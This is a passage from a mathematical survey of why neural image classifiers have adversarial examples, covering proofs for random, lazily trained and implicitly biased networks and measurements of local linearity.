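The same conditioning gives the weighted sum of every hidden unit after a step of $s$ times the gradient. Each sum changes in three small ways: it is rescaled slightly, it picks up some independent noise, and it shifts in the direction that lowers the unit's own contribution to the output. The first two effects average out over the units. The third has a consistent sign and adds up to

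$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \approx f(x) - \mathrm{sign}(f(x))\; s\;\mathbb E[\sigma'(g)^2] ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation and $g$ a standard normal number. For ReLU the expectation is 1/2, and $f(x)$ is normal with variance 1/2. A step of length 1.96 therefore changes the sign in about 95% of random networks, exactly as for a random linear function. At ImageNet's dimension this is 0.5% of the input's length.

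The weaker notion of linearity implies that the true distance to the boundary is at most about the first-order distance, but it leaves open whether the boundary is closer in some other direction. The general theorem also gives no rate at which the probability approaches 1, though Montanari and Wu prove one for networks with one hidden layer and activations of bounded slope. Keeping the failure probability near $\eta$ requires an input dimension of order $\log(1/\eta)/\eta$ but a width of only a power of $\log(1/\eta)$, with unspecified constants.

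### Convolutional networks

All of these proofs rely on fully connected layers. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, so it has far fewer independent random weights.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoids the problem with a proof that uses neither gradients nor linearity. Let the input have $n$ positions with $d$ channels each. If the first layer's weights have a rotationally symmetric distribution, then applying the same rotation to the channels at every position doesn't change the distribution of the network. The proof can therefore replace a fixed input and a random network with a randomly rotated input and a fixed network. The rotated copies of the input form a curved high-dimensional surface. By isoperimetry, any region that covers a sizeable fraction of this surface is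 close to almost every point on it. If the output is positive on a sizeable fraction of the surface and negative on another, almost every point on the surface is therefore close to a point where the output has the opposite sign.

It remains to show that neither sign's share of the inputs is too small. For odd activations, such as tanh, this follows when $d$ is even, because negating the input is then a rotation and reverses the sign of the output. The argument uses no other property of the later layers, so the theorem holds at any width and depth. For ReLU, Daniely needs random weights in every layer, constant depth and enough channels, and shows that each sign very likely has a share of at least $1/\log d$.

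The guaranteed perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input, or smaller for typical inputs, but $d$ counts only the channels at one position. With 64 channels and 1,024 positions, the scale for a typical input is $1/64$, or 1.6%, compared with 0.4% for a fully connected network with as many inputs. The bound is useless for a colour photograph, which has only three channels. The proof also doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

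Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use the three bounds again to reach the smaller scale in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For an input whose entries are at most 1 in magnitude, they prove that one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are well away from zero, the step's length is a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the input's length, where $N$ is the number of entries across all positions and channels. The proof requires constant depth, widths that don't increase too much from layer to layer, and a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it. They conjecture that similar ideas work for ReLU.

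The proof bounds the gradient from below by showing that the Jacobian of the convolutional layers has a large Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Showing that the gradient changes little requires a bound on how much a random convolution can stretch its input. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so the proof splits its large matrix into one small block per frequency and applies standard random-matrix bounds to each block. It follows that the gradient changes by at most a third of its guaranteed minimum length within the relevant ball. The error bound for the local linear model then puts the true distance between 0.75 and 1.5 times the first-order distance.

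Daniely and Mehalel point out that linearity is unnecessary if the activation's slope is bounded away from zero. The gradient then has at least a constant length at every input, not just at $x$, so an attacker who keeps following it must bring the network's output to zero within a constant distance, even if the path curves.

The theorem applies to networks whose last layer gives every position its own random weights, so it excludes networks that average over all positions, like the toy network described earlier. In those networks, the first-order distance can be a large share of the input's length.

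| Proof | Networks | Widths allowed | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Shacham | Fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | Each layer far narrower than the last | Local linearity |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Subexponential in $d$ | Local linearity in a ball |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | Local linearity in a ball |
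| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation, constant depth | Any that grow with $d$ | Linearity along the gradient |
| Daniely | Convolutional; odd activations at any depth, or ReLU at constant depth | Any for odd activations; more than logarithmic for ReLU | Isoperimetry |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth, constant depth | At least logarithmic in the number of positions, without large increases between layers | Lower bound on the Jacobian's norm, and local linearity in a ball |

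### How close the boundary can be

The theorems so far give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound that is not much smaller. They let the hidden layers become infinitely wide, so that the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The networks can include convolutions, fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling. For an input of dimension $d$ with entries of order 1, the $\ell_1$ distance to the boundary (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) is with high probability at least of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. In every $\ell_p$ norm, a perturbation that reaches the boundary must be at least of order $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input.

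The proof conditions on the output at $x$ and bounds how much a Gaussian random function can differ from that value within the $\ell_1$ ball. It relies only on the strong correlation between outputs at nearby inputs and doesn't use gradients. The constants are loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For a fully connected network with $d = 3{,}072$ and an input of length $\sqrt d$, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that no perturbation of $\ell_1$ size below 0.021 changes the sign. For a random linear function, the corresponding figure is about 0.95, some 45 times larger. Pooling also reduces the guaranteed distance, by a factor of 8 if the network reduces a 32 × 32 image to 4 × 4 positions before its first fully connected layer.

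The proofs also bound how far an input can move in a direction fixed in advance before its label changes. It can move a constant fraction of its own length, which agrees with the tolerance to random noise seen in the linear case.

In experiments on 200 random residual networks, with 10 random inputs each, the median distance grew as $\sqrt d$ in $\ell_1$, stayed constant in $\ell_2$ and shrank as $1/\sqrt d$ in $\ell_\infty$, starting from about $d = 100$. The random linear function has the same scaling.

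A Lipschitz constant gives another lower bound. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so the output at $x$ divided by it is a distance within which the sign can't change. For ReLU networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p \asymp \begin{cases} \sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)} & 1 \le p < 2,\\[2pt] d^{\,1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eH)} & p \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

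The width must be at least of order $dH^6\ln(eH)$. With the weights scaled so that the output at $x$ has a standard deviation of about $\|x\|_2$, the $\ell_2$ distance is at least of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d\ln(eH)}$. Earlier bounds for networks with biases grew exponentially with depth. For common bias distributions, Dirksen and colleagues replace that growth with a factor of about $\sqrt H$ plus a term logarithmic in the width.

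For $\ell_1$ perturbations, dividing by the Lipschitz constant guarantees only a distance of order 1, up to the depth factor, while De Palma and colleagues guarantee about $\sqrt d$. At a typical input, the gradient's largest entry is only of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ under this scaling, but somewhere in the input space a random network is far more sensitive to a single coordinate. The Lipschitz constant depends on where the network is most sensitive, however far that is from $x$. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a large Lipschitz constant also doesn't explain why adversarial examples are common or easy to find, because that depends on how the function behaves near each input.

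### From random weights to trained ones

The estimate of Gao and colleagues has to assume that the gradient's direction is random and that the local linear model holds out to the boundary. These proofs derive both for fully connected random networks of constant depth. The direction is random because the weights are, and the linear model holds out to the boundary once the layers are wide enough. The proofs fix the input in advance, but this limits the result only slightly. If the failure probability is at most 1% for each input, then for any distribution of inputs, at least 90% of networks have the adversarial example on at least 90% of inputs.

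The existence of adversarial examples in random networks is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem. Daniely's proof uses only symmetry and geometry, so it would also work for a function that bends sharply near every input. The success of a single gradient step is better evidence, but it tests linearity in only one direction.

None of the methods applies unchanged to networks after ordinary training, because they all rely on the independence or symmetry of random weights. Bartlett and colleagues therefore leave for future work the question of whether networks trained from a random start remain nearly linear and are fragile for the same reason. The easiest case to analyse is a network whose weights stay close to their starting values.

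De Palma and colleagues conjecture that their guarantee extends to trained networks if the training labels are typical of those the random network would produce. They prove it for Bayesian inference when a random network of the same kind generated the labels, because the learned function, averaged over possible labels, then has the same distribution as an untrained network. They also trained residual networks to tell odd from even digits on MNIST and to separate two groups of classes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The median $\ell_1$ distance stayed close to that of random networks on MNIST and fell by a factor of about three on CIFAR-10. Training thus left the distances on a similar scale, but we can't tell from distances alone whether the trained networks were still nearly linear.

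## Proofs for trained networks

In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values that they keep nearly all of their initial randomness. This is possible because each weight in a wide enough network has to move only slightly for the network to fit its training data. Theorists have studied lazy training closely because they can prove that gradient descent succeeds there.

### Weights that barely move

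Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of width $m$ and output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The inputs are $d$-dimensional vectors of length 1, and each hidden unit's weight vector starts as a standard Gaussian vector, with a length of about $\sqrt d$. They call a network lazy if no unit's weight vector moves more than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its start during training, for some constant $C_0$. They prove that, for any input fixed in advance, moving the input by one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ very likely changes the sign of every lazy network's output. The result holds for any training method, including adversarial training, that keeps the weights this close to their start.

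The proof uses the same three bounds as for random networks. Each of the $m$ units has an output weight of magnitude $1/\sqrt m$, and training moves it by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, so the network's output changes by at most $C_0$. For the same reason, the gradient changes by at most $C_0$ if no unit switches on or off. The gradient's initial length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$, so this change is relatively small in high dimensions. Training can also switch units on or off at $x$, but only those whose weighted sum started within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero, which is roughly $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units.

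This also explains how a lazy network can be accurate. Because inputs have length 1, a gradient component of constant length along the class difference is enough to separate the outputs of the two classes. The random component is longer by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, but it is nearly perpendicular to the difference between any two given inputs, so the two components affect the difference in outputs by similar amounts. But an attacker can change the output much faster by moving the input along the random component. The cosine between the gradient and the class difference stays of order $1/\sqrt d$, as the random-Jacobian assumption predicts, even if the network classifies well.

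The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until $d$ reaches about 3 million. For MNIST, where $d = 784$, the lower limit would be 8.8 million units and the upper limit 141. The evidence at practical sizes therefore comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell 0s from 1s on MNIST, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped training if any unit left the lazy region. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the shortest gradient step that changed a label, measured relative to the image, shrank like $1/\sqrt d$.

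They also ran adversarial training, moving the weights back into the lazy region after every step. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0 = 10$, accuracy under attack fell to zero for perturbations slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$. At 784 pixels this is 18% of the image's length, whereas 7% is enough for 95% of random linear functions. When they let the weights move slightly further than $25/\sqrt m$, the networks became completely robust to perturbations of length 0.2. So at least on this easy task, the weights need to move very little to leave the lazy regime. For 1,000 units, $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. But a unit's weighted sum has a size of about 1, so a movement of 0.79 is enough for training to control which units are on.

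According to Kumano and colleagues, earlier work showed that adversarial training finds robust networks in the kernel regime, another name for lazy training. This appears to contradict the theorem. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2019 result by Ruiqi Gao and colleagues, which bounds the error under attack only on the training data and assumes that a robust network exists near the starting weights. That assumption is probably false if no lazy network is robust, although the two groups use somewhat different activations and output weights.

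### A direction shared by all inputs

Lazy training also preserves the similarity between gradients at different inputs. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the perturbations produced by one gradient step on each input in a dataset. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm1$, the perturbation is a negative multiple of $y\nabla f(x)$. The paper proves that for a random network with one hidden layer, with high probability, a linear classifier can recover all the labels from the perturbations alone.

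The classifier uses the direction $g = \sum_j a_j w_j$, the same one that gives random networks their universal adversarial perturbations. If coin flips replace the masks, then with inputs of length $\sqrt d$ the inner product $g \cdot \nabla f(x)$ has mean $1/2$ and variance

$$\frac{5}{4m} + \frac1d + \frac{2}{md} .$$

For $m = 1{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the standard deviation is 0.04, so the inner product is positive at virtually every input. The sign of the perturbation's component along $g$ then reveals the label. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to the true masks and to lazily trained networks, where the initial $g$ still works. (As printed, the second proof needs $1/\log m$ to be below $1/32$, or a width of more than $10^{13}$.)

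Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbations were also almost perfectly linearly separable for much smaller networks, using two-layer convolutional networks with widths from 4 to 256 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout the network's training when the learning rate was 0.001. When the learning rate was 0.1, the perturbations became less separable as training went on, but they remained easier to classify than the images.

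The gradients may have kept their common direction despite this decline. The perturbations come from the gradient of the loss, which weights the rows of the Jacobian by the network's errors, and those errors carry less information about the label once the network fits the data. Zhang and colleagues partly restored separability by making the output probabilities more uniform when they computed the perturbations, an adjustment that doesn't change the Jacobian.

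### Directions that the data do not use

Some of the initial randomness can survive training even if the weights move a long way. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that all inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$, with $d_\perp$ dimensions perpendicular to it. The network has one hidden layer with random initial weights of variance $1/d$, and gradient descent trains only this layer. As in the single training step described earlier, each example changes the weights $w_j$ of unit $j$ only by adding a multiple of itself. The examples all lie in $P$, so training never changes $w_j^\perp$, the component of $w_j$ perpendicular to $P$.

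At an input $x$ in $P$, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$ is

$$\Pi_{P^\perp}\nabla f(x) = \sum_{j\text{ on}} a_j\, w_j^\perp .$$

Which units are on depends only on the components of their weights within $P$, because $w_j^\perp \cdot x = 0$. The sum therefore adds independent Gaussian vectors that training has neither changed nor selected. If $k$ of the $m$ units are on, it has independent entries of variance $k/(md)$ in $d_\perp$ directions, and its length is about

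$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{d_\perp}{d}} .$$

Theorem 4.1 of the paper guarantees that the length is at least $1/\sqrt2$ of this value, with probability at least $1 - e^{-d_\perp/16}$. The random-Jacobian assumption holds exactly for this part of the gradient in a trained network. With half the units on and 95% of the directions unused, the length is 0.69, almost the same as the 0.71 of an untrained network's full gradient.

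The first-order distance in these directions is the output divided by this length. Training increases the output but leaves the length about the same, so the network can become more robust in unused directions just by becoming more confident. Under the logistic loss, the output grows slowly once the network fits the data. Melamed and colleagues argue that for the examples with the smallest margins, the output stays below about $\log^2 d$. For $d = 3{,}072$ this is 65, which is more than the length of the input. With an output of 10, the first-order distance would be about 15, or 26% of the length of a CIFAR-sized input and 4% of the length of an ImageNet-sized one.

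They also prove that adversarial perturbations exist in these directions, without using local linearity. Their perturbation points along $\sum_j a_j w_j^\perp$, the part of $g$ perpendicular to $P$, so the same direction works for every input in $P$, up to sign. For an input with positive output, moving against this direction lowers the weighted sum of every unit with a positive output weight and raises all the others. The perturbation's length is at most

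$$8\sqrt2\;|f(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{d_\perp}} ,$$

where $k'$ counts the active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the label. The proof needs $d_\perp \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, to keep the random overlaps between units small. Even if nearly all directions were unused, this would allow at most 8 hidden units for a CIFAR-sized input and about 200 for an ImageNet-sized one.

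The gradient in unused directions is left over from initialisation, so smaller initial weights reduce it in proportion. A penalty on the squared weights also shrinks it, multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 100,000 steps shrink it about 150-fold. Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of initial scale on three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data, but had almost no effect for attacks within the data subspace.

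Real images lie only approximately in a small subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary slightly in the others, and a training set with more examples than dimensions can span the whole space. Training on such a set moves the weights in every direction, though slowly where the data vary little. The result resembles Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, except that the tilt can come from initialisation as well as overfitting.

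### Near-linearity in the unused directions

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed and colleagues prove that the network is nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale for perturbations perpendicular to $P$. They keep the same setting except for the activation, whose slope must change by at most $L$ per unit of input and never fall below some $\beta > 0$. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, satisfies both conditions.

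Theorem 4.1 of the MALT paper bounds the change in the gradient. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $v$ perpendicular to $P$ with $\|v\| \le R$,

$$\big\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\big(\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\big)\big\| \le 20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{d_\perp}} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Theorem 4.2 bounds the gradient's length from below:

$$\big\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\nabla f(x)\big\| \ge \beta\sqrt{1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}} .$$

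Corollary 4.3 combines them. If $\beta$ is constant, $d_\perp$ is a constant fraction of $d$, the width is at least of order $d_\perp$, and $R$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d_\perp}$, then the gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of its length.

Theorem 4.2 as printed needs an extra factor of about $\sqrt{d_\perp/d}$, because the weights have only $d_\perp$ random coordinates perpendicular to $P$. Omitting the factor is harmless when $d_\perp$ is a constant fraction of $d$. The printed corollary is also missing a logarithm, so $R$ has to be smaller than $\sqrt{d_\perp}$ by more than a logarithmic factor.

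The proof treats the trained network as a random one in the directions perpendicular to $P$. At $x + v$, the weighted sum of unit $j$ is $w_j \cdot x + w_j^\perp \cdot v$. Training determines the first term, which acts like a bias, but the weights in the second term keep their random initial values. The argument of Bubeck and colleagues for smooth activations then applies, with a grid that covers only the perpendicular directions.

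The proof needs both conditions on the activation because the effect of training within $P$ is unknown. With ReLUs, training could leave many units close to switching at $x$, so a short step could change the gradient sharply. Training could also turn most units off, leaving almost no gradient. Melamed and colleagues suggest that Gaussian data or lazy training would make these conditions unnecessary.

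If nearly all directions are unused, the gradient bound for $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 hidden units is about $0.2R$ at ImageNet's dimension and $1.4R$ at CIFAR-100's. The gradient's length is less than 1 for a leaky ReLU, so for CIFAR-100 the theorem guarantees little even at a distance of 1. The theorem also does not cover changes to the gradient within $P$ or attacks that move along the data. The paper's measurements on much larger classifiers test near-linearity without these restrictions.

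### Fragility that comes from the data

Training can also produce fragile networks whose gradients depend entirely on the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They train both layers with the logistic loss for unlimited time. Gradient flow then favours networks with small weights relative to their margins, a tendency called implicit bias. If one rescales the limiting network so that its smallest margin is 1, the weights of each unit are a weighted sum of training examples:

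$$w_j = a_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \sigma'_{ij}\, x_i , \qquad b_j = a_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\,\sigma'_{ij} .$$

Here $b_j$ is the unit's bias, $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $\sigma'_{ij}$ indicates whether unit $j$ is on at example $i$, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is positive only for examples with a margin of exactly 1. These formulas depend on the initial weights only through which units are on.

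Suppose that there are $n$ examples of length $\sqrt d$ and that the inner product of any two is at most $p$ in magnitude. Let $u = \sum_i y_i x_i$. For a unit with a positive output weight,

$$w_j\cdot u \;\ge\; a_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,(d - np) ,$$

because each example contributes $d$ from its product with itself and loses at most $np$ to the others. If $np < d$, moving along $-u$ lowers the weighted sums of all units with positive output weights, and the same calculation shows that it raises those with negative ones. The direction $u$ therefore works for every training example, up to sign. As Melamed and colleagues point out, this result covers only training examples and strictly limits their number and correlations. For random examples $p$ is at least about $\sqrt d$, so the inequality allows no more than about $\sqrt d$ of them.

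A simple case shows how fragile these networks are. Take $n$ exactly perpendicular examples, half of them in each class, and leave out the biases. One network that satisfies the weight conditions has a single unit for each class:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1d\sum_{y_i=1}x_i\cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1d\sum_{y_i=-1}x_i\cdot x\Big) .$$

Its output is 1 on every positive example and $-1$ on every negative one. From a positive example, the shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero moves along $-u$ and has length $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the minimum-distance rule tolerates perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d/2}$. Where both units are on, the cosine between the gradient and the difference between two opposing examples is $\sqrt{2/n}$. For $n = d$ this is of order $1/\sqrt d$, the same order as under the random-Jacobian assumption, although the gradient is not random.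 With a fixed number of examples, the cosine wouldn't shrink as $d$ grows.

Another network that satisfies the conditions has one unit per example, $f(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x/d)$. It is about equally fragile, but the local linear model at a training example does not show this. Only that example's unit is on there, and the gradient is small. The other units have a weighted sum of exactly zero, so a small step can switch on every unit of the opposing class at once, and their small contributions add up.

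Giving each of these units a threshold of $1/2$ would prevent this. The network $f(x) = \sum_i 2y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x/d - 1/2)$ fits the same examples and is far more robust.

| Network | First-order distance | Distance to zero output | Both distances for $n = d = 3{,}072$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per class | $\sqrt{2d/n}$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| One unit per example | $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{2d/(n+2)}$ | 55 and 1.4 |
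| One unit per example, with thresholds | $\sqrt d/2$ | $\sqrt d/2$ | 28 and 28 |

Gradient flow can't converge to the network with thresholds, even if it trains biases. Suppose a unit with a positive output weight had a negative bias. The formula for $w_j$ implies that the unit's weighted sum would be below zero at any negative example, so the unit would be off there. Only positive examples would then contribute to $b_j$, making the bias positive or zero, which contradicts the assumption. The fragility therefore comes from the solutions that training reaches, not from the data or the architecture.

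*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same weight formulas to clustered data. It shows that the total weight the examples in one cluster contribute to the network is at most of order $1/d$, however many examples the cluster contains. A tight cluster therefore acts roughly like a single example in the calculation above, and $n$ becomes the number of clusters. This removes the strict limit on the number of examples, but the clusters must still be nearly perpendicular.

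These perturbations lie within the span of the data, whereas those of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi are perpendicular to it. Smaller initial weights make the network more robust only to the perpendicular kind. This is consistent with their MNIST experiment, where the scale of the initial weights hardly affected attacks within the data subspace.

### Adversarial training in deep networks

The theorems above all concern networks with one hidden layer. Kumano and colleagues analyse adversarial training in deep networks by tracking the statistics of the weights. Their networks have $L$ trainable layers of width $N$, with or without skip connections, between a first and a last matrix that are random and stay fixed. They assume that $N$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of outputs $K$ are all large, that the weights start as independent Gaussians, and that the activations are linear on each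 side of zero, as ReLU is. They make no assumptions about the data.

Kumano and colleagues define adversarial loss as the largest change in the network's outputs that a perturbation of limited size can cause. Treating the Jacobian as random gives a quick estimate. If its entries are independent with variance $c/d$, each row has length about $\sqrt c$, so a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ can change any one logit by up to about $\epsilon\sqrt c$, regardless of $d$ or $K$. For the network itself, they derive an upper bound that also depends on neither, and their numerical experiments indicate that their bounds are tight.

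They then track how training against this loss changes the variance of the weights. This training shrinks the weights considerably. In deep, narrow networks without skip connections, the gradients vanish even with carefully chosen initial weights, whereas ordinary training can avoid this with the right initialisation. Networks with skip connections remain trainable under both kinds of training.

Training also reduces the network's capacity, measured by a norm of the weights that reflects how much the function can vary. After $t$ training steps, the capacity is of order

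$$L - \frac{tL^2}{N} .$$

Up to constants, this reaches zero at $t = N/L$, so it can hold only for times much shorter than that. For ten layers of width 1,000, $N/L$ is 100 steps. Kumano and colleagues found that width also strongly affects robustness in fully trained networks, which are past the early stage that the theory describes.

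## Measurements of how far the linear approximation holds

The theorems about trained networks cover those with one hidden layer or the first steps of training. For larger networks, researchers test the local linear model by perturbing an input and comparing the network's output with the linear model's prediction.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the prediction error

$$e(\delta) = \|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - J(x)\,\delta\| .$$

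How far the linear approximation holds depends on the direction of the input change $\delta$. Random directions are an easy test, since a network can be nearly linear along most directions and still curve sharply along the few that an attacker would use. An adversarial direction is a harder test, but it covers only one path. The size of the approximation error also means little on its own, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes the error ten times larger without changing any label or first-order distance. Dividing the error by the predicted change removes this dependence on scale, but the ratio becomes unstable where the predicted change is close to zero.

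Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for the worst error in a whole ball, and they use the loss instead of the logits:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\, \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla \ell(x) \,\big| .$$

The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The search for the worst $\delta$ uses 50 steps of gradient ascent, so the true maximum may be higher.

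The local linearity measure $\gamma$ mixes the curvature of the network with the curvature of the loss. Suppose a two-class network is exactly linear and some perturbation in the ball lowers the margin from 5 to −5. The loss rises by 5.0, but its linear approximation at $x$ gives a rise of only 0.07, so $\gamma$ is at least 4.9. A large $\gamma$ may therefore just mean that a small perturbation can change the network's prediction.

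Qin and colleagues' results imply that, up to the error of a quadratic approximation, no perturbation in the ball can raise the loss by more than $\gamma + \sqrt{2\gamma/p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class at $x$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 0.57, so the probability of the correct class stays just above one half in the worst case. A small $\gamma$ on a confident prediction therefore means that the loss is nearly flat, which is a stronger property than being nearly linear.

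Melamed and colleagues measure the change in the gradient,

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} ,$$

which is the fraction $\kappa$ from the error bound, taken at a single point instead of over a ball. If $\alpha$ stays small along the attacker's path, the linear model predicts the output on that path well. It can also be large when the prediction is good, because it counts changes perpendicular to the path, which don't affect the output there. And a small $\alpha$ on one path can't rule out a shorter route to the boundary elsewhere.

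One can also count the ReLU units that switch on or off between $x$ and $x+\delta$. This takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how much each switch changes the gradient. The count is also easy to misread as a measure of the size of a linear region. If 99.9% of 100,000 units keep their state, 100 have switched, and a single switch is enough to leave the region.

### Results for image classifiers

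Melamed and colleagues measured $\alpha$ on two classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attacks. They changed each input coordinate by up to 8/255 for WRN-28-10, a convolutional network for CIFAR-100, and by up to 4/255 for Swin-L, a vision transformer for ImageNet. They divided each perturbation into 100 equal steps and averaged over the test images. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Each small step along the gradient changed it little, but the changes accumulated, and $\alpha$ varied a lot from image to image.

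The average $\alpha$ was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity at the mesoscopic scale. The support is fairly weak because the definition requires $\alpha$ to approach zero as the dimension grows. The two networks also have different architectures, and the limit on ImageNet was half as large.

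The step along the gradient was also shorter than the longest step an attacker could take, because the gradient was scaled only until its largest entry reached the per-pixel limit. If the entries were normally distributed, this step would have about a quarter of the $\ell_2$ length of a step that changes every pixel by the full limit.

In a second experiment, Melamed and colleagues plotted the logits as the input moved from an image to its adversarial example, alongside the linear predictions. In most examples the curves closely resemble the predicted straight lines. They look less linear for one of the images on which AutoAttack had failed. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that the network is less linear in directions where adversarial examples are hard to find, which would make the linear model least reliable on the images that appear most robust.

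Roth and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, measuring how the linear approximation's error at the last hidden layer changed with distance from the input. The adversarially trained network stayed close to its linear approximation, even in adversarial directions, up to the smallest perturbation size that fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. The ordinary network deviated much more over the same range.

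This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Roth and colleagues report the absolute error, and they find that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian's singular values. A network with smaller slopes can have a smaller absolute error even if its error is just as large relative to those slopes. The reference distance also lies beyond the ordinary network's boundary for nearly every image, so the error at that distance overstates the error at the boundary.

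Their second measurement, which doesn't have this problem, tracked the Jacobian's largest singular value at increasing distances from the input. It became large near the data point in the ordinary network but stayed low in the adversarially trained one. An ordinary network therefore tends to be more sensitive a short distance from the input than at the input itself, which would make the first-order distance too long.

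Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ during adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The training attack took between 1 and 16 gradient steps.

| Attack steps in training | Order of $\gamma$ on training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
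| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A fragile linear network could also produce a large $\gamma$, so the values near 10 don't prove that the first two networks are nonlinear. Plots of the loss around one test image, a deer, are better evidence. The surface is jagged after training with one or two steps and much smoother after training with eight.

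### Nearly straight across many linear regions

The slope can stay nearly constant even when the input crosses into other linear regions. A numerical example shows how much this depends on whether the changes in slope cancel.

Suppose a network's output initially falls at a rate of 1 along a path of length 1, and the path crosses 1,000 evenly spaced kinks, each of which independently raises or lowers the slope by 0.01 with equal probability. Although each linear piece covers only about a thousandth of the path, the slope changes mostly cancel. The final slope typically differs from the initial one by about 0.32, and the linear model's prediction for the whole path is typically off by about 18%. If every kink changed the slope in the same direction, the slope would change by 10 and the error would be five times the predicted change.

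The number of regions also depends partly on width. Splitting each hidden unit into two that switch at slightly different points and contribute half as much each doubles the number of kinks but barely changes the function. A network with a smooth activation has no linear regions, yet it can be closer to linear over the relevant distance than a ReLU network with large linear regions.

Measurements of region size are only indirect evidence of how far the linear approximation holds. Roth and colleagues measured the share of activations that an input has in common with a noisy copy of itself. Adversarial training increased this share around test images, which suggests larger linear regions, but had no effect around inputs drawn uniformly at random. They proved their linear theory of adversarial training for perturbations inside a single region, but report that it holds approximately in a much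 larger area, as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant.

### Curvature

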